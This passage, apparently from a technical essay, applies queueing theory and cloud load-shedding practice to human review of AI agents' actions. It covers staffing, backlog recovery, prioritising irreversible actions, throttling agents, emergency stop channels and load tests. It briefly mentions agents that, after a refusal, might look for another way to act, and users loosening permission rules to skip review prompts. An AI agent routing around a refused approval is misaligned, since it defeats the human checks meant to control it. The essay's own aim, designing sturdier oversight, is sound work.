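A pipeline loaded below the threshold will always recover, but recovery may be very slow. With duplicates merged, the tired team can decide 75 cases an hour and receives 70, so its backlog shrinks by only five cases an hour. A two-hour stoppage leaves 140 cases waiting, which would take the team 28 hours to clear, compared with less than five hours at normal speed.

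InfoQ's *The Mathematics of Backlogs* points out that a system with just enough capacity for its normal traffic never clears a backlog without intervention. The capacity a team needs depends on how soon it wants to recover:

capacity needed = normal load × (1 + length of stoppage / time allowed for recovery)

To recover from a two-hour stoppage within four hours, the team must be able to decide 105 cases an hour, even when tired. A short surge can also take a long time to clear. AWS's *Avoiding insurmountable queue backlogs* gives the example of a customer whose traffic goes unchecked for 30 minutes while operators find the problem. If the queued messages amount to ten times what the system can process in that time, the backlog takes 300 minutes to clear.

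### Why square-root staffing does not prevent a loop

Call centres and other staffed services often decide how many people they need with a rule called square-root staffing:

staff = a + β × √a

Here a is the number of people the work would keep busy, and β sets the quality of service. For the review team, a is 7 and its square root is about 2.6, so a β of 1.1 gives ten reviewers. The Erlang C formula predicts that 22% of cases wait and that the average wait is 27 seconds. By this standard, the team is well staffed, although its load is almost three times the stable threshold of 25.

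The square root in the rule comes from chance variation in how many staff are busy. *Service Differentiation in TV Queues* (Liu, 2019) starts from an imaginary service with unlimited staff. If customers arrive independently, the number of busy staff follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its average. Spare staff of about one standard deviation absorb most ordinary bunching in arrivals. Liu's version also recalculates the load through the day to allow for a predictable morning peak.

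Chance variations partly cancel out in a large team, so it needs proportionally fewer spare staff. With 7,000 cases an hour, the same rule gives 730 reviewers, of whom only 30 are spare. About a fifth of cases still have to wait, but the team runs at 96% of capacity, so a surge of a little over 4% is enough to overload it, compared with about 43% for the ten-person team.

A sustaining loop multiplies the load, so the spare capacity needed to withstand it must grow in proportion to the load, not to its square root. If agents resubmit each case twice and fatigue cuts reviewers' capacity by a quarter, 7,000 cases an hour would require just over 2,800 reviewers. The square-root rule doesn't account for this because it assumes that arrivals don't depend on the queue. It also assumes a fixed working speed, whereas *Multiclass Queue Scheduling Under Slowdown* argues that staffing decisions must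 allow for the slowdown that delays cause.

### Shorter queues and fewer copies

A short queue limit, which saved the simulated server, would also protect the review team. If agents wait an hour and the tired team decides 75 cases an hour, the limit must be below 75 waiting cases. For steady traffic, Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* recommends a much shorter queue, at most half the number of requests the server can work on at once. For ten reviewers that means five waiting cases, or three minutes of work. Google accepts longer queues where traffic comes in bursts.

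The limit makes the review team turn away some cases it could have handled. With room for five cases, the team would turn away about 1% of cases on an ordinary day. The limit fails if agents immediately resubmit refused cases. It also does not suit flags on finished actions, because the team must keep those. Amazon's shopping site has a similar constraint, since Amazon would rather accept an order and let a backlog build up than refuse it.

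When AWS has a backlog of messages it must keep, it sometimes moves the old ones to a second queue so that new ones don't wait behind them. A review team could move actions that can no longer be undone to a second queue and first review those that still can be. Someone needs to be responsible for the second queue, because otherwise it might never be opened.

Retry limits cap amplification, but some tasks then fail when one more attempt would have succeeded. The limits also miss requests that an agent has reworded or submitted as part of a new task. Google combines retry limits with an error message that means "overloaded; don't retry", and recommends randomized exponential backoff. The randomness keeps 100 agents that lost contact at the same moment from all returning at once.

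When software merges duplicates, it attaches a resubmission to the case already in the queue, so the reviewer sees one case and one decision answers both. Duplicates can also arise inside the team. Amazon's message queues give a message to a second worker if the first takes too long, in case the first has crashed. AWS warns that an overloaded service can multiply its own work this way, and has workers either stop when their time is up or regularly signal that they are still busy. A review tool that reassigns slow cases needs the same safeguard, or two people will investigate the hardest ones.

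Merging requests is dangerous when they only look alike. An agent might ask to delete a folder, wait two hours, and ask again after someone has put new files in it. If the software merged the two requests, a reviewer who had seen only the old contents could approve deleting the new files. The software should merge requests only if both the action and what it acts on are unchanged. Otherwise the newer request should replace the older one.

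### Slowing the agents

Slowing the agents reduces the load at its source. AWS describes a simple way to do this: software periodically measures the backlog and lowers the limit on new work as the backlog grows. If the tired review team has 110 cases waiting, cutting new cases from 70 an hour to 35 would shorten the recovery from 22 hours to less than three.

Agents can also limit their own requests. Google's clients count how many requests they have sent in the last two minutes and how many the service has accepted. When a client has sent twice as many as were accepted, it starts to refuse some of its own requests before sending them. This spares the service the work of rejecting them, but it works poorly for clients that rarely send anything. An agent that needs one approval a day would have too few recent requests to judge when to hold back, so a shared limit would suit it better.

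Slowing the pipeline delays work, which can form a new surge if the limit ends suddenly. People may also get around the limit. Many Claude Code users wrote broad permission rules to avoid prompts, and a team whose agents are waiting has the same temptation.

Separate quotas keep one team's agents from using up all the reviewers' time. Google sets a quota for each customer and lets the quotas add up to more than the total capacity, because customers rarely all reach their limits at once. Letting quotas exceed capacity is riskier when agents share a base model, because they can all go wrong at the same time.

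### Which cases reviewers see first

When reviewers cannot check every action, they should check the irreversible ones. Google gives every request one of four levels of importance, and an overloaded server rejects the least important requests first. The last column of the table shows these levels adapted to a review queue.

| Google's level | What Google uses it for | Possible use in a review queue |
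|---|---|---|
| Critical plus | Requests whose failure would seriously affect users | Irreversible actions that could do severe harm |
| Critical | Ordinary requests from live services | Actions that are costly to undo |
| Sheddable plus | Batch jobs that can try again minutes or hours later | Actions that remain easy to undo for a day or more |
| Sheddable | Work that can often fail in part and sometimes completely | Spot checks of routine actions |

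Google expects a service to have enough capacity for all normal traffic at the top two levels. If 20 of the review team's 70 cases an hour are at those levels, they are below the threshold of 25, even with two resubmissions. This helps only if, whenever the team is overloaded, software removes the other 50 cases before they reach a reviewer.

During the October 2025 outage, engineers similarly held back background work on Amazon's Lambda service so that requests with someone waiting for an immediate answer could go first, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025). They then relaxed the limits gradually and had cleared the backlog by 2:15 p.m. At Netflix, requests that users start can take capacity from less important traffic, as Mendiratta explains in *Enhancing Reliability Using Service-Level Prioritized Load Shedding at Netflix*.

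Prioritizing some cases may leave routine ones waiting indefinitely. It also stops helping if every case is labeled top priority, so neither the agent nor the team that runs it should choose the label. Work can also be wasted if reviewers keep approving the first steps of new tasks while half-finished ones time out. *Using load shedding to avoid overload*, by Amazon engineer Yanacek, advises services to put requests that finish a piece of work ahead of requests that start one. If a task needs five approvals, reviewers should handle the fifth before the first approval of another task of equal risk.

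Reserving reviewers for severe cases protects those cases more firmly than a label does, but makes the team less flexible. Suppose ten of the 70 cases an hour are severe and two of the ten reviewers handle nothing else. On an ordinary day, severe cases would wait two minutes on average, compared with 27 seconds if all ten reviewers shared one queue. If routine cases tripled to 180 an hour, a severe case arriving an hour into the surge would wait almost an hour in the shared queue, but still only about two minutes in the reserved one. Letting severe cases go to the other eight reviewers when both reserved ones are busy would remove most of the extra wait on ordinary days. The reserve fails if the surge consists of severe cases, as it might after a real incident.

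### A record of what was dropped

Load shedding helps a review team only if software drops the cases. If a person needed one minute to turn each case away, a surge of 600 cases an hour would leave a team of ten no time for reviews.

Yanacek writes that when a service rejects a request, Amazon records details such as who sent it and what was requested. Alarms alert engineers if there are many rejections. Amazon also excludes rejected requests from its response-time figures, because if a service rejects 60% of its traffic almost instantly, its median response time can look excellent while the requests it accepts are slow. A manager who counted automatic rejections in a review queue as decisions would be misled in the same way.

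Shedding can also hide the need for more staff. Yanacek warns that it may keep servers just below the activity level at which the system would add more. Similarly, a review team that drops its excess cases has a short queue, so its manager may see no reason to hire. Staffing reports should therefore include the number of dropped cases alongside the queue length.

The record also lets the team estimate how many faulty cases it missed, but it is useless if it becomes another backlog that nobody reads. If software let 1,000 cases through during a surge and reviewers later check a random 300 without finding a fault, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than about ten of the 1,000 were faulty.

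When a class of actions repeatedly floods the queue and operators cannot answer in time, *SARC* suggests having the software always block those actions. This removes the escalations and any feedback loop they sustain, but it also forbids some useful work.

### Controls that still work during an overload

Operators need a way to slow or stop the agents without relying on the overloaded queue. OpenAI's engineers had no independent way to intervene during the company's December 2024 outage. A separate channel costs money to maintain, and because it bypasses normal checks, it also needs strict limits on who can use it.

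Emergency controls tend to decay because nobody uses them. Google warns that code a service never runs often doesn't work, and recommends keeping a few servers close to overload so that their protections operate regularly. It also advises having a quick way to turn off complicated load shedding, which can start when it isn't needed or create a feedback loop. A company could apply this advice by pausing a few agents through the emergency channel every week and letting a duty manager switch off automatic shedding.

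Yanacek calls the load balancer's health check the most important request an overloaded server receives, because a late answer takes the server out of service. Failed checks also removed working machines from service in Amazon's 2025 outage. A review tool that marks people absent after ten minutes without a click could likewise remove reviewers who are busy with difficult cases.

### Who pays for delay and who pays for missing checks

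When a company slows its agents, the teams that use them notice within hours and can say what they lose from the delay. The harm from skipping checks comes later and often affects other people, such as customers whose records an agent has deleted. If the company does neither and expects overloaded reviewers to work faster, the reviewers suffer too.

A company that bears only part of the harm from unchecked actions may let them through when waiting would be better overall. In an invented example, holding 100 actions for a day costs the company €20 each, or €2,000. Letting them through unchecked carries a 1 in 1,000 risk per action of €50,000 in harm, so the expected harm is €5,000. If the company would bear only a fifth of that, its expected cost is €1,000, and skipping the checks looks cheaper than waiting. Someone who represents the people at risk should therefore have a say in which cases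 the pipeline may let through unchecked.

It also matters whose requests wait. Google considers it vital that only customers who exceed their quota get errors. In a review queue, this rule gives the team whose agents cause a surge a reason to fix them. Where no single customer is at fault, Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* suggests sending errors to a consistent subset of clients so that the rest are served well. That is efficient for a search engine, but a company that always delayed the same department's agents would probably push that department to avoid review.

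Google also limits the burden on its operations staff. Its on-call engineers should handle at most two events on average in a shift of eight to 12 hours, according to Ilmo's *My notes on the SRE book*. If operational work takes up more than half of a team's time, the excess goes elsewhere until the share falls. A similar rule for AI oversight could send excess reviews to the teams that deploy the agents. Those teams know the work well but have an interest in approving it, so independent reviewers should still handle irreversible actions.

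Such rules depend on clients cooperating, and engineers do not yet know how to ensure that they do. AWS's *Good Performance for Bad Days* (2025) includes incentives for client cooperation in its list of open research questions on metastable systems.

### Testing whether the pipeline recovers

Engineers can begin testing without human reviewers by substituting a program that waits about six minutes and returns a decision, much as the emulator built by Isaacs and colleagues waits instead of doing real work. They can then send the pipeline five or ten times its expected volume. Yanacek advises engineers to assume that a service will fail in the worst possible way if they have not tested it far beyond its breaking point. Goodput should level off near capacity and stay there as the load rises. If it falls towards zero, the pipeline needs stricter limits.

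The second test is a surge followed by a return to the normal load. Google recommends checking whether a service can leave its degraded state without help and, if not, how far the load must drop. It also recommends testing both sudden and gradual increases, because their results can differ. The length of the surge should also vary, because in the database experiment by Huang and colleagues, one extra second was enough to cause lasting failure instead of recovery.

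Restarting with a full backlog tests the rules for discarding, merging and setting aside old cases. Engineers fill the queue with a day's cases, let existing approvals expire, and then switch the pipeline on. The review team would then face 1,680 cases, which would take 56 hours to clear at normal speed, and no reasonable number of spare reviewers would solve this. For a service whose servers keep crashing, Google advises admitting perhaps 1% of traffic at first and increasing it gradually. Readmitting agents in small groups, as in the example of the lapsed permissions, follows the same principle.

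Simulated reviewers do not get tired, so the last test needs real ones. Yanacek describes testing overload by keeping the load constant and removing servers. Doing the same with reviewers avoids flooding them with invented cases. Five of the ten reviewers could take the whole queue for three hours while the others stand by. They would receive 70 cases an hour and decide at most 50, so about 60 would be waiting when their colleagues returned. The full team should clear those in two hours. If it takes much longer, either fatigue is slowing the reviewers or resubmissions are adding work. The exercise should include planted faults and leave out any action that cannot safely wait. It puts no extra load on the people who handle escalations, so they need a separate exercise.

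Small tests can continue between the large ones. Microsoft's guidance on throttling recommends dropping a few requests at random in normal operation to check that clients respond properly. Doing this with agents would show whether they wait after a refusal or look for another way to act.

Before the test, the company should choose a recovery time as a pass criterion. For example, the backlog must clear within five hours of the load returning to normal, without anyone intervening. Reviewers must also catch as many planted faults as usual, or they could pass by skimming. Five hours would suit a company whose surges rarely come twice in a day and whose urgent cases have reserved reviewers. The table applies this limit to a one-hour surge of 210 cases, three times the normal load, with duplicates merged.

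| Team | Cases waiting when the surge ends | Time to clear them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviewers at normal speed | 110 | 3.7 hours | Pass |
| 10 reviewers slowed by a quarter | 135 | 27 hours | Fail |
| 12 reviewers slowed by a quarter | 120 | 6 hours | Fail |
| 13 reviewers slowed by a quarter | 113 | 4.1 hours | Pass |

A team that merges duplicates therefore needs three more reviewers to recover in time, even if fatigue slows all of them for the whole period.
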